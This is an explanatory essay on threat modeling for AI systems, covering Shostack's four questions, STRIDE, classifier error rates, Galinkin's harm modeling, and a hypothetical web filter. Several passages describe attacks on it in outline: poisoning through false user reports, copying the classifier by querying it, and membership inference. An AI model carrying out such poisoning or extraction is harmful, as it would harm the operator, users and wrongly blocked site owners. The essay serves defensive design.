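# Threat modeling for AI systems: attacks on the system and harms to its users

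## Threat modeling in software security, and what a classifier is

Threat modeling is a structured way for a team to look for what could go wrong with a system while still developing it, and to decide what to do about it. The practice comes from software security, where developers have used structured versions of it for more than 25 years, according to *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025). The team usually produces a document that records which dangers it foresaw, how the design addresses them, and what the team chose not to protect against. For example, a team may decide not to protect the product from its own administrators. For an AI system, the team asks both how someone could harm the system, as security engineers always have, and how the system could harm its users or the people it judges.

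Writers on AI use "threat model" in three ways. In software design, it is an account of what could go wrong with a particular system and what its makers will do about it. In a machine-learning paper about attacks, it is the set of assumptions about the attacker, for instance that they can change a few pixels of an image and see the model's answers but cannot read its parameters. In the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish, it is a route by which a model could lead to severe harm, such as the steps of a cyberattack that a novice could complete only with a model's help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its danger thresholds from such routes, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains how to map them. The four questions that organize much of today's threat modeling are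 part of the software design practice.

### The four questions

The questions come from Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft and now runs a consultancy that teaches threat modeling. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates their wording to revisions made between 2006 and 2014. He warns against rephrasing them, for reasons that explain a good deal about the practice.

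To answer *What are we working on?*, the team needs a picture of the system that everyone can agree on. A whiteboard sketch is enough to start. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to review the entire product, including finished parts that are hard to change. The answer also establishes the team's point of view. If one team writes a mobile app and another writes the server behind it, each is best placed to deal with threats to its own part, and each does better work when it states which part that is.

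The question *What can go wrong?* is deliberately loose. Engineers can get stuck on whether a problem counts as a "threat", but they don't need that term to name the problem. Checklists help people start, but Shostack wants colleagues who have never seen one to be able to answer too. The looseness is also useful for AI because the question doesn't assume an attacker, so "the filter blocks a harmless page" is as good an answer as "a criminal breaks into the server".

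The question *What are we going to do about it?* has four kinds of answer, all familiar from risk management. The team can mitigate a risk by adding a control such as encryption, eliminate it by dropping or redesigning the feature that creates it, transfer it to someone else, as insurance does, or accept it. Asking "how are we going to fix that?" would leave room for little beyond adding a control. To illustrate elimination, Shostack describes a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. Protecting the pictures is a heavy burden, and the company never uses them again, so it is better off not collecting them. Shostack also does not count the repairs themselves as part of threat modeling, which may end once the team has found the problems and put them on its list of work. People who do count the repairs come to think of the practice as slow and heavy.

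The question *Did we do a good job?* began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed the bugs. Shostack later widened it to include whether the work was effective, whether it was efficient, and whether the people who did it would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, has "good enough" in place of "good". Shostack sees the point of that for beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run, since it is hard to say what good enough would be. This is the question that practitioners are worst equipped to answer. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from inside Microsoft, Hernan, Lambert, Shostack and a fourth author conceded that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

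### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Teams often answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. Its arrows show how data moves between the system's processes (running programs), its data stores (such as files and databases), and outside parties (the people and other systems that supply or receive data).

Data-flow diagrams are older than threat modeling. Threat modelers added the trust boundary, a dotted line that marks where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. One such boundary lies between the public internet and a private network, and another lies between an ordinary program and the core of the operating system. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a request that crosses a trust boundary often needs a check on who sent it and what the sender may do, and the system may have to treat the data as untrusted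 until the data is validated.

The team then uses the diagram to look for threats. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist named for the initials of the six kinds of security threat it covers. Microsoft used to ask its developers simply to brainstorm from the diagram. In *STRIDE chart*, Shostack (2007) reports that brainstorming worked a lot better with some structure, and pairs each kind of threat with the security property it violates.

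| Threat | Example | Property it violates | Where it applies on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or website | Authentication | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Altering a file, or a message on its way across a network | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Sending an email and denying it | Non-repudiation | Outside parties, processes, data stores that hold logs |
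| Information disclosure | Putting a customer list on a public website | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Crashing a website | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Turning a limited account into an administrator's | Authorization | Processes |

Microsoft took some time to work out the last column. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* recounts that teams at first went around the diagram asking what the spoofing threat was for every component, then the tampering threat, and so on, until they noticed that some combinations make no sense. A data store holds data but has no privileges to elevate. An outside party may be a person, whom an attacker can impersonate and who can deny having done something, but the other four categories do not fit. All six categories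 apply to processes.

The sources disagree about one cell of the table, repudiation for data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out, but the later Microsoft post includes it because data stores hold logs, and a log is usually the evidence against someone who denies an action. Attackers who flood the log with junk entries can deny their actions more safely. The later version seems better for any system whose operator may have to show afterwards what happened.

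Hernan and colleagues apply the method to a small system. A company wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople, analyze them on a central server and produce weekly reports. In the diagram, the salespeople are outside parties, and the program on the server that collects and analyzes the files is a process. The server also has two data stores, one for the results and one for the list of sales machines. A trust boundary separates the salespeople's laptops from the server. The first draft of the diagram showed data going into the results database but nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned any readers, and a designer might consider them out of scope, but for security purposes the diagram should include anyone who can read the sales figures.

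The team then takes the elements one at a time:

- The files travel from laptop to server along a data flow. Someone could alter the figures on the way, read them, or make the server unreachable, which would hurt most on the last day of a quarter.
- The collecting program is a process, so all six categories apply. A rival who sets up a convincing fake server will receive the sales data directly, which is spoofing that leads to disclosure. A salesperson could overwrite figures already on file and then deny it.
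- The list of sales machines is a data store. An attacker who tampers with it can add a bogus salesperson or delete a real one.

All this still missed an easy attack. A salesperson competing with a colleague for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales data twice, without impersonating anyone or falsifying a figure. Hernan and colleagues caught the problem only when they consulted a catalog of known attacks, which included a question about whether the data flow had any defense against repeated messages. So the six categories are prompts, and a team still needs knowledge of real attacks to get much out of them. Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out to measure how much STRIDE's users overlook. Language models now have a companion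 checklist, PHANTOM-B, which Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Whitepapers and Advisories* describes as an analog of STRIDE.

The categories also assume that somebody is misusing the system. If an arithmetic error in the sales program makes the company underpay an honest salesperson, no row of the table covers it. In ordinary software, developers can treat such an error as a bug and leave it to the testers. This is harder with classifiers, because they routinely produce wrong answers even without a bug.

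### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of its machine learning course, uses spam detection as an example. The model reads an email and produces a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the email is spam. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the email is labeled "spam"; if it is below, the email is labeled "not spam". Emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled spam when the threshold is 0.5, but only the second is when the threshold is 0.95.

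The score is an estimate, so the label can be wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways. By convention "positive" means the class that the classifier is looking for, however unwelcome that class may be. A true positive is a spam email labeled as spam, and a true negative is a legitimate email labeled as legitimate. A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive, of which 200 are spam:

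| | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled "spam" | 180 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Labeled "not spam" | 20 false negatives | 792 true negatives |

Each kind of error has its own rate, and the two rates have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the classifier flags:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 8 / 800 = 1%

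The false negative rate is the share of all harmful cases that it misses:

false negative rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives) = 20 / 200 = 10%

People often quote accuracy instead, which is the share of all labels that are right (97.2% here). Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. Google points out that if only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate and useless. Its false negative rate is 100%, which makes the failure obvious.

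Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer cases, so false positives tend to fall and false negatives tend to rise. Lowering it does the reverse. Course material from the Swiss university EPFL notes that the right threshold depends on the application. In a medical screening test, for example, a missed illness may be far worse than a false alarm, in which case a low threshold makes sense. Someone chooses the threshold or accepts the software's default, and a threat model can examine that choice like any other design decision.

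The surrounding system, not the classifier, then acts on the label, and that action determines how serious an error is. The same wrong label might add a line to a log, show a warning that the reader can dismiss, or permanently delete a message. A design review examines a system's planned architecture, data and operation before its release. One of the design review questions in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) is what actions, if any, follow automatically from the model's predictions.

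### An invented example: the web filter

A hypothetical web filter runs on the network of an employer or school. For each page a user tries to open, it takes in the address, text and code, along with a few facts about the site, such as its age and language. A classifier turns these into a score for how likely the page is to be malicious, meaning that it spreads harmful software or tricks people into giving up their passwords. If the score is above the threshold, the filter immediately blocks the page and shows a notice in its place, without a person reviewing the page first. If the score is below the threshold, the page opens as usual.

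The filter logs every visit, score and block. Users can report pages that it blocked or let through by mistake, and the operator adds those reports to the classifier's next set of training data.

On a data-flow diagram, the users and the websites are outside parties, the classifier is a process, and the log and the training data are data stores. One trust boundary runs between the websites and the filter, because whoever writes a malicious page also chooses much of what the classifier will read. Another runs between the users and the training data, because users' reports can be mistaken or dishonest.

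"Positive" here means malicious. After a false negative, a dangerous page opens, and the user may well assume that the filter has checked it. A false positive blocks a harmless page that the user may have needed, and the site loses a visitor. Both the user and the site's owner are affected persons, a term for anyone the system's output affects, whether or not they use the system. The user sees the notice and can send a report, but the owner of a blocked online shop has no account with the filter's operator, receives no notice, and may learn of the block only when a customer calls to ask why the shop has gone.

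## Harm to the system and harm from the system

Galinkin, then at the security company Rapid7, argued in 2022 that threat modeling for AI should cover losses that involve no attacker, such as the customers an honest shop loses when a filter blocks it. He compares ordinary threat modeling to checking a house's locks, windows and entrances for ways to get in. A team building an AI system should look for ways to attack it, and also work out how the system could put its users at risk, which is closer to checking whether the house is safe to live in.

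Galinkin turned to security because he found the usual tools of AI ethics inadequate. Fairness metrics, which compare how a model treats different groups, can take a great deal of computation and rarely remove all the harm. Explanations of a model's predictions make people more confident in those predictions even when the explanations are wrong. Security engineers had long accepted that they could not prevent every break-in, so they also worked on detecting and responding to them. Galinkin wanted AI developers to treat harm to users the same way, and the development lifecycle he proposed includes a step called "harm modeling".

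### Who causes the harm, and what kind it is

Galinkin sorts harm to users by its cause. In user-on-user harm, one user harms another through the system. System-on-user harm, such as a wrongful block, needs no attacker. To look for user-on-user harm, he suggests asking whether the users are fully independent of one another. People with their own pocket calculators are independent, because nothing one person types changes another's sums. But students using the web filter can affect one another, because one student's false report can end up in the training data and affect which pages the rest of the school can open.

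Most of the standard attacks on AI count as user-on-user harm in this scheme. In poisoning, for example, an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A security engineer would normally call that tampering and think of the operator as the victim, whereas Galinkin is thinking of the other users, who receive the model's bad answers. Both descriptions are right, but they lead to different repairs. The operator needs a clean copy of the data to retrain from, and the users need someone to find and lift the wrongful blocks in the meantime.

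Galinkin also divides harms by kind, using a distinction from a 2017 lecture by Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society. An allocative harm is an improper distribution of resources based on group membership, as when a bail-setting algorithm discriminates against one group of defendants. A representational harm reinforces the subordination of a group based on identity, such as race, gender or class. Galinkin warns that representational harms are harder to quantify.

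A single mistake by the web filter could cause both kinds of harm. Suppose it wrongly blocks sites in one language more often than sites in others, much like the malware classifier in Galinkin's example. Speakers of that language lose access to pages they need, which is an allocative harm. Other people on the network keep seeing a danger notice over pages in that language and may come to associate its speakers with crime, which is a representational harm. If the operator lets users click past the notice, the speakers regain most of their access, but the notice still appears. The operator can also count blocked pages by language, but can't tell from the log what classmates concluded from the notice.

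Galinkin calls the two divisions parallel, though at one point he lists allocative and representational harms under the harms the system causes. It seems better to keep the divisions parallel, because an attacker can produce either allocative or representational harm. For example, a group of users could report every page in a language they dislike until the classifier treats the language as a warning sign.

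The allocative and representational categories also omit some harms. Galinkin defines "harm" by them, yet one of his recurring examples is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. A broken leg doesn't allocate resources by group or reinforce any group's subordination. The shop that the filter blocks because of some quirk in its code may not fit the categories either, since its owner may not belong to any relevant group. Galinkin obviously means to include such cases, so his definition is narrower than he intends. A team can use Crawford's categories to look for harms to groups, but it needs to list injuries and one-off losses separately.

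### Microsoft's question about customer harm

Microsoft had come close to the same idea three years earlier. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gave the company's reviewers prompts for AI products. One prompt is to identify actions the model or product could take that would harm customers, online or in the physical world. Read on its own, that prompt covers a wrongful block.

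The material under the prompt is much narrower. It begins with attacks that affect the physical world, and every example involves an attacker: someone tricks a self-driving car into ignoring stop signs, or manipulates a chatbot into trolling harmless users. The related threats it lists are all ways to copy a model or extract information from it. Of the eight review questions, the closest to the web filter's problems is what it would take to get the model to return a result that tricks the service into denying access to legitimate users, but the filter can deny them access without anyone tricking it.

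Some of Marshall and colleagues' questions apply even without an attacker. They ask what a false positive would look like, what the consequences of a false negative would be, and how a team would know its outputs were wrong if no errors were reported. But they list the question about false positives and false negatives under suppliers and dependencies, and the one about unnoticed wrong outputs under corrupted training data. A reviewer could therefore answer every question under "customer harm" without considering either.

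Shostack criticized the guidance two months later, in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He counted three of the eight questions as concerning trolling or bad publicity, and thought the list was influenced too much by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users goaded into posting abuse in 2016. He was surprised to find so little about bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some races, or software that rates job applicants differently depending on the race their names suggest. A companion document did list six unintentional failures beside eleven attacks, and one of the six might have covered bias. This was "distributional shifts", a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Shostack thought the term was a poor reminder to look for bias, because a model can pick up bias from training data that represent the world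 accurately. He acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias at some other point in its process, but would have liked some redundancy.

Both the Microsoft guidance and Galinkin's proposal tell a team to think about harm to people. Galinkin adds that the team should do so even when it can't think of anyone who would attack the system.

### Direction and intent

Engineers who work on power stations and railways have argued about similar distinctions for decades, using the terms "safety" and "security". In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. Other people use "safety" for accidents and "security" for malice. The two usages often classify a case the same way, since a typical attack comes from outside the system and a typical accident hurts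 people outside it. But a flood that wrecks a control room is a security problem under the first usage, because it harms the system, and a safety problem under the second, because it is an accident.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) proposes a way to make explicit which distinction people mean when they use the terms "safety" and "security". SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. The paper uses the framework to compare definitions of the two terms in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and finds that the sectors' definitions were inconsistent and overlapped. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018), a later literature review, summarizes the clear cases. In these, a security risk is malicious, originates in the environment and may affect the system, while a safety risk is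 accidental, arises from the system and may affect the environment.

Writers on AI have inherited the ambiguity between "safety" and "security." *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two by intent, with unintentional failures under safety and deliberate attacks under security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for them, separates them by whether the harm comes from the system or is done to it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as separate dimensions and warns against conflating them. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include protection against attackers without saying so, policymakers who use the term more narrowly may leave that protection out. At least one American funding program for safe learning systems has explicitly excluded research on securing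 them against adversaries.

Not everyone would put all this under threat modeling. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) keeps attacks and unintentional failures in separate categories on the ground that threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats "threat" as a term from security and uses "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, and some engineers think hazard analysis is the right tool for harm from the system. Whichever method a team prefers, it has to cover the same events, and crossing direction with intent is a convenient way to check that it has. Here is the web filter again, with one event for each combination:

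| | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the system | A competitor submits thousands of pages, records which ones the filter blocks, and trains a copy of the classifier | A disk fails and the operator loses a month of the log |
| Harm from the system | A vandal pastes text from known scam pages into a public forum, and the filter blocks the forum for everyone | The filter blocks an honest shop whose checkout code resembles code that thieves use |

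STRIDE was designed for attacks like the competitor's. Backups and maintenance address the disk failure, and most operators have these without calling them threat modeling. Galinkin's user-on-user harm corresponds to the vandal's case, and his system-on-user harm to the honest shop's.

The vandal leaves the classifier, the data and the log unchanged, and the filter reacts to scam text as its designers intended. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which trolls use certain words in a way that leads an AI system to ban those words, and people whose names match them lose access. A team that looked only for damage to its own system could miss such attacks.

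The team has to estimate an event's likelihood differently depending on which column it is in. Qi and colleagues point out that accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so past data are a decent guide to future accidents. Attackers choose which failures to cause, so a failure that comes up by accident once in a million cases can come up every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. Perhaps only one harmless forum a year happens to contain the combination of phrases that sets off the filter. Once the vandal has found the combination, the team can't use that rate to predict how many forums the filter will block next week.

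It isn't always clear which column a case belongs in. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system bad inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as some of Tay's users did. Students might report the school's homework page as malicious for a joke, not knowing that the operator uses the reports for training. For the filter's defenses this is as bad as sabotage, because the classifier trains on the same false reports either way. It seems sensible to count the students as attackers when choosing defenses, and to remember that they may far outnumber real saboteurs.

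Karanikas objects more basically to the distinction between system and environment. Malicious people can be inside a system, like the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, and an accident can begin outside one, as the Fukushima nuclear disaster did in 2011. These are good objections to sorting events by where they start, but the table above sorts them by where the harm lands, so both examples fit. At Fukushima, the damage to the plant was harm to the system, and the radiation that escaped was harm from it. If one of the filter operator's engineers quietly exempts a friend's scam site, that is harm from the system with an attacker, even though the attacker is an insider. Karanikas is still right that the answer depends on where the team draws the edge of the system. For the filter, the team should say whether users' reports are inside it.

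### How one harm leads to another

Suppose a student who runs an online shop wants to get rid of a rival. The student files dozens of reports calling the rival's page malicious, and the operator adds them to the training data. So far only the system is harmed, because its data are corrupt but every page still opens. When the operator retrains the classifier, the new version scores the rival's page above the threshold. The filter then blocks the page, and the rival starts losing visitors.

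The attack may do far more damage than the student wanted. If the rival built the page with a popular shop-building program, the new classifier may give high scores to features that thousands of other shops share, and their owners will then lose visitors too. The blocks also continue after the student has left the school, and an engineer who investigates one will see what looks like an ordinary false positive.

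This kind of poisoning is plausible. Marshall and colleagues give the example of attackers who submit antivirus software as malware, so that a classifier learns to flag it and customers' machines stop using it. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an adversary defeats some security property of an AI system and the system then misbehaves and harms people or property around it. Because the security failure causes the safety failure, they regard security as often a precondition for safety. They add that a security failure doesn't always lead to a safety failure. If the operator had noticed the student's reports before retraining, the rival would not have been harmed.

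Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how attackers change the safety argument for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The hazards stay the same, they say, but the team may have to revise its judgment of how likely each one is to end in an accident. A team that has already listed "the filter blocks an honest shop" as a harm should also ask who would profit from the block and whether that person could cause it. A rival shop would profit, and it could use the report button to get the honest shop blocked.

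Accidents can also weaken security. Karanikas complains that the literature dwells on security failures that cause accidents and neglects the reverse, such as a fire that destroys surveillance cameras. The filter's operator, for example, might get so many complaints about blocked shops that it exempts every site made with the shop-building program. Criminals could then get past the filter by building their pages with the same program.

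*Not All Anquan Is the Same* points out that a safety mechanism can give attackers something to attack. The report button lets users correct wrongful blocks, but the student also used it to poison the system. Removing it would stop the poisoning but leave users with no remedy for mistakes. A team that examined attacks and wrongful blocks in separate meetings might well make conflicting recommendations, to remove the button in one meeting and enlarge it in the other.

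### Cases that strain the division

Privacy leaks belong in both rows. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's answers to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. The filter's training data include pages that users reported, and one of those might be a private booking page at a clinic, whose address only the patient and the clinic would know. An attacker who has the address and can tell that the classifier trained on the page learns that somebody at this employer probably visited the clinic. STRIDE classifies this as information disclosure, a threat to the system, but the attack harms the employee and leaves the filter working as well as before.

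The sources classify such leaks differently. Galinkin counts them as user-on-user harm. Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue and would have a company's privacy staff lead the response, but they include it in their guidance because the fields overlap. The disagreement matters because a leak that security staff leave to privacy staff may go unhandled. The easiest solution is to record the leak once, name both the operator and the employee as harmed, and make one person responsible for it.

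Information can also leak without an attacker. If the operator emails each department head a weekly summary of blocked pages, and one summary shows that an employee tried to open a site about debt counseling, the employee has lost some privacy even though the feature worked as intended.

The word "user" is also a problem because it doesn't cover everyone affected, such as the shop's owner or the pedestrian in front of the self-driving car. The attacker may not be a user either. Galinkin cites an attack on a Tesla in which a strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign made the car read it as 85. Anyone with tape could have done that, endangering other people on the road as well as the driver. Galinkin mentions harm to "users and third parties" and wants teams to consider people outside the organization, but the names "system-on-user" and "user-on-user" leave those people out. Microsoft's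 term "customer" is even narrower. An employer buys the filter, so strictly speaking even the employee who sees the blocked page is not the customer.

The data-flow diagram makes the omission easier. A team following its arrows from the websites will ask what a website could do to the filter, but nothing on the diagram prompts them to consider how the filter could harm a website. SEMA's word "environment" is better here because it includes everybody, though it is vague enough that a team still has to write down who is in it.

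The hardest case is a system that works exactly as specified and does harm anyway. Criminals often set up new sites for their scams, so a site's age is useful evidence, and a well-trained classifier will give new sites higher risk scores. The filter will therefore block the pages of some honest businesses in their first weeks, when blocking does them the most damage. There is no bug, the training data are accurate, and the filter meets its target for false positives. This is Shostack's point about representative data again. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety in terms of failures, and that kind of definition doesn't easily cover this case unless the specification itself counts as a mistake. The operator might reasonably answer that it isn't one, because ignoring a site's age would let more scams through.

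Those blocks weren't accidental either, since the operator chose the threshold and knew roughly how many harmless pages it would block. Karanikas argues that an event should be classed as security or safety according to whether someone intended the outcome, because people often do things deliberately that turn out badly. That helps with honest mistakes, but the operator foresaw the blocks without wanting them, so neither "malicious" nor "accidental" fits well. The table's columns therefore separate cases only by whether an attacker is present.

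The person who controls a system may use it to harm its users deliberately. Suppose an employer sets a web filter to block a labor union's website. The staff lose access without any break-in or error, because the paying client chose to block the site. A team that has decided not to protect the product from its own administrators will leave this harm off its list of threats. To include it, the team would have to treat its customer as an attacker.

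## When in development the work is done

An operator can most easily stop employers from using a web filter to block a union's website while the filter is still being planned, by leaving out the setting that lets customers add sites to the block list. Once a few hundred employers have bought the filter with that setting, removing the setting means taking away something they paid for. Many harms similarly result from a choice that could have been made differently at first but later became hard to reverse. Threat modeling is more useful before that point, though how much more is less certain than people usually claim.

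### A cycle of five steps

Galinkin arranges the work in a cycle of planning and review, design review, harm modeling, penetration testing and incident response. He intends teams to add these steps to their existing process of designing, training, testing and deploying a system, without replacing any of it.

Planning and review come before anyone writes code. The team uses what it learned from earlier systems and past incidents to write a plan of what it will do and what must be in place before development begins. The plan should include what people will do if the team has to switch the system off. For a sentencing algorithm, Galinkin suggests that judges could go back to working as they did before they had it. The web filter's operator might fall back on a published list of known malicious addresses, which would miss new scams but still provide some protection.

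In the design review, the team turns the plan into an agreed design. By the end, the team should know what the system is for, which algorithms it uses, where the data come from, and where the predictions and logs go. Galinkin suggests asking how the team will notice drift, a growing difference between the data the system receives and the data it trained on. He also suggests asking whether the logs will let someone trace a bad result that a user reports, and whether any of the model's features (the facts it uses about each input) could cause trouble. If the team decides against a precaution, such as calibrating the scores, it should write down why.

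Galinkin's version of threat modeling, called harm modeling, covers both attacks and accidents. After the design is reviewed, people from across the organization ask "what if" questions about it, considering outsiders as well as users. They list possible harms and, where they can, precautions to build before release.

Galinkin lets this step run alongside training, tuning, testing and deployment. He doesn't defend the overlap at length, but most of it makes sense, because the "what if" questions depend on the design and not on a trained model. A team can ask what happens to a shop whose page the filter blocks before the classifier is finished. The harm modelers and testers can also help each other. A harm modeler who worries about new businesses can ask the testers to measure the false positive rate separately for sites less than a month old. If the testers find a high rate for some other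 kind of site, the harm modelers can look into a problem they hadn't thought of.

Deployment is a less suitable stage for harm modeling. Galinkin recommends having precautions ready before launch because fewer people suffer the harm and the team doesn't have to take a running system offline to install them. Harm modeling that is still going on after launch loses both advantages.

Penetration testing starts when the system is ready to deploy or already running. Trusted people attack it with the methods a real attacker would use and report the weaknesses they find. Galinkin widens the usual scope to include ways to harm users and harms that need no attack. He wants testers to test the whole system as deployed, because the parts around a model can cancel its faults or make them worse. For example, the filter might have a list of trusted sites that it never blocks. A scam page on one of those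 sites would open no matter how high the classifier scored it, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal the problem.

Incident response begins when someone discovers a harm that the earlier steps missed, perhaps through a user's complaint or a news report. The team works out what the harm is and how far it extends, and decides whether to switch to the fallback. Then it looks for the cause, starting with whatever changed since the system last worked acceptably. If an update went out that morning, the team checks whether the previous version would have caused the same harm. If not, the team can vary the system's components to find out which ones contributed to it.

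The team also has to repair the damage to the people affected. Galinkin considers this harder than fixing the cause because nobody has settled who owes what to whom. The team uses what it learns in the next round of planning and review, which is both the first and last step of the cycle.

Galinkin expects each trip around the cycle to be shorter than the one before. Sometimes the cycle ends because the team decides during review and planning not to use an AI system. He wants teams to always compare a system's risks and benefits with those of using no AI. Some faults may be impossible to fix while keeping the system both useful and fair. Suppose the filter's operator finds that the classifier can't tell honest new shops from new scams. The operator should then compare the classifier with the list of known malicious addresses, which it would use instead. A team with a fallback plan has already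 done part of this comparison and can give up the classifier with less disruption.

### Threat modeling before or after the design review

Security engineers disagree about whether to model threats before or after reviewing the design. Those who model threats first want reviewers to have a thorough list of threats so that they can concentrate on the risks that matter. Galinkin puts the design review first because he thinks the range of possible threats to a system nobody has designed is too broad to be useful. He accepts either order, depending on the organization's maturity and preferences.

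Scandariato and colleagues explain why a team needs at least part of the design to model threats. At the start of a project, the team may know only that it has to protect customers' credit card details from theft. It can't work out how someone would steal them until it knows where the system keeps them and how they move around. A system that stores all its data in one place has different weaknesses from one that spreads the data across many machines. If the parts communicate over a public network, the team has to consider who might eavesdrop.

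A rough sketch of the system's main parts is enough to start threat modeling. Waiting for the full architecture would be too late, because the threats are supposed to influence it. Scandariato and colleagues rely on the "Twin Peaks" model of software development, in which a team works out its requirements and architecture together and keeps revising each in light of the other. The team can model the threats again once the architecture is more detailed.

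Microsoft's guidance on secure design describes a third arrangement, in which the team must create the threat model before the security design review, which examines it. The team still documents what the system does and outlines its architecture before looking for threats.

These positions are closer than they sound, because part of the disagreement is about what "design review" means. Galinkin means setting out and examining the whole design, while Microsoft means checking the security analysis of a design the team has already sketched. None of these sources proposes waiting until the design is finished.

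The argument for waiting is stronger for attacks than for harms that need no attacker. Nobody could foresee that a student would poison the web filter with false reports until the team had decided to train on users' reports. But the team can foresee that the filter will block an honest shop, and that the owner won't know why, once it knows that a fallible classifier will block pages automatically, which may be on the first day.

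It seems best to list harms to people as soon as the system's purpose is clear, add attacks once there is a sketch of the architecture, and review both lists as the design fills in. The early list of harms will be short and vague, but it has the advantage of existing before anyone has decided what the classifier will predict.

### What each decision makes hard to undo

The table lists eight decisions about the filter, roughly in the order a team would make them. The choices are invented, and some are deliberately bad.

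| Decision | The team's choice | Harm that may follow | What it takes to undo after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Whether users would report the page as malicious | The filter blocks pages that people merely dislike | A new definition, new labels and a new classifier |
| Labels | Contractors label sample pages, including some in languages they can't read | Harmless pages in those languages get high scores | People who read the languages must label the pages again |
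| Data | Known scam pages, plus the most popular honest sites | Small honest shops look unusual and get high scores | Collecting the missing kinds of page and retraining |
| Features | The site's age and language, among others | New businesses and speakers of some languages lose out | Retraining without the feature, though other features may reveal the same thing |
| Threshold | Low, to catch nearly every scam | Many wrongful blocks | Changing one number, but the shops don't recover lost sales |
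| Automatic action | Block at once, with no human check | Every false positive takes effect immediately | Hiring reviewers, or persuading customers to accept warnings instead |
| Appeals | A report button for users only | Site owners can't contest a block | Building and staffing a second channel, and finding the owners already affected |
| Updates | Retrain every month on users' reports | False reports turn into wrongful blocks | Returning to an older classifier and clean data, if the operator kept them |

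An engineer can raise the threshold in a minute, but changing the target, which is what the model learns to predict, means redoing most of the work done since the target was chosen. Raising the threshold may still do little for people the filter has already harmed, because a shop that closed as a result won't reopen.

Record-keeping is also easy to overlook. If the operator doesn't store the language of the pages it blocks, it may be unable to work out later which groups of people it treated worse. If it starts recording the language later, the pages it blocked earlier may have changed or disappeared.

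A well-known case from American health care shows how much can depend on the target a model is trained to predict. Some health systems offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so they use software to decide who would benefit most. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that this software often predicts a patient's future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm and found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need. Unequal access to health care made white patients more likely to seek treatment, so they cost more than equally sick Black patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower risk scores.

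Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a program with 1,000 places, that would be 465 Black patients instead of 177. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats the percentages.

A careful tester could easily have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Comparing its accuracy for the two groups would therefore have shown nothing wrong. Better spending data wouldn't have helped either, because the spending itself reflected unequal access to care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and that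 such problems can stay invisible if ethical review begins only after a model has been trained and validated.

The designers could still change the target afterwards. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of need made the selection fairer and more accurate, and they later developed a corrected algorithm. But a correction doesn't give earlier patients the care they missed. Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical center and might not apply to others. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats this caution.

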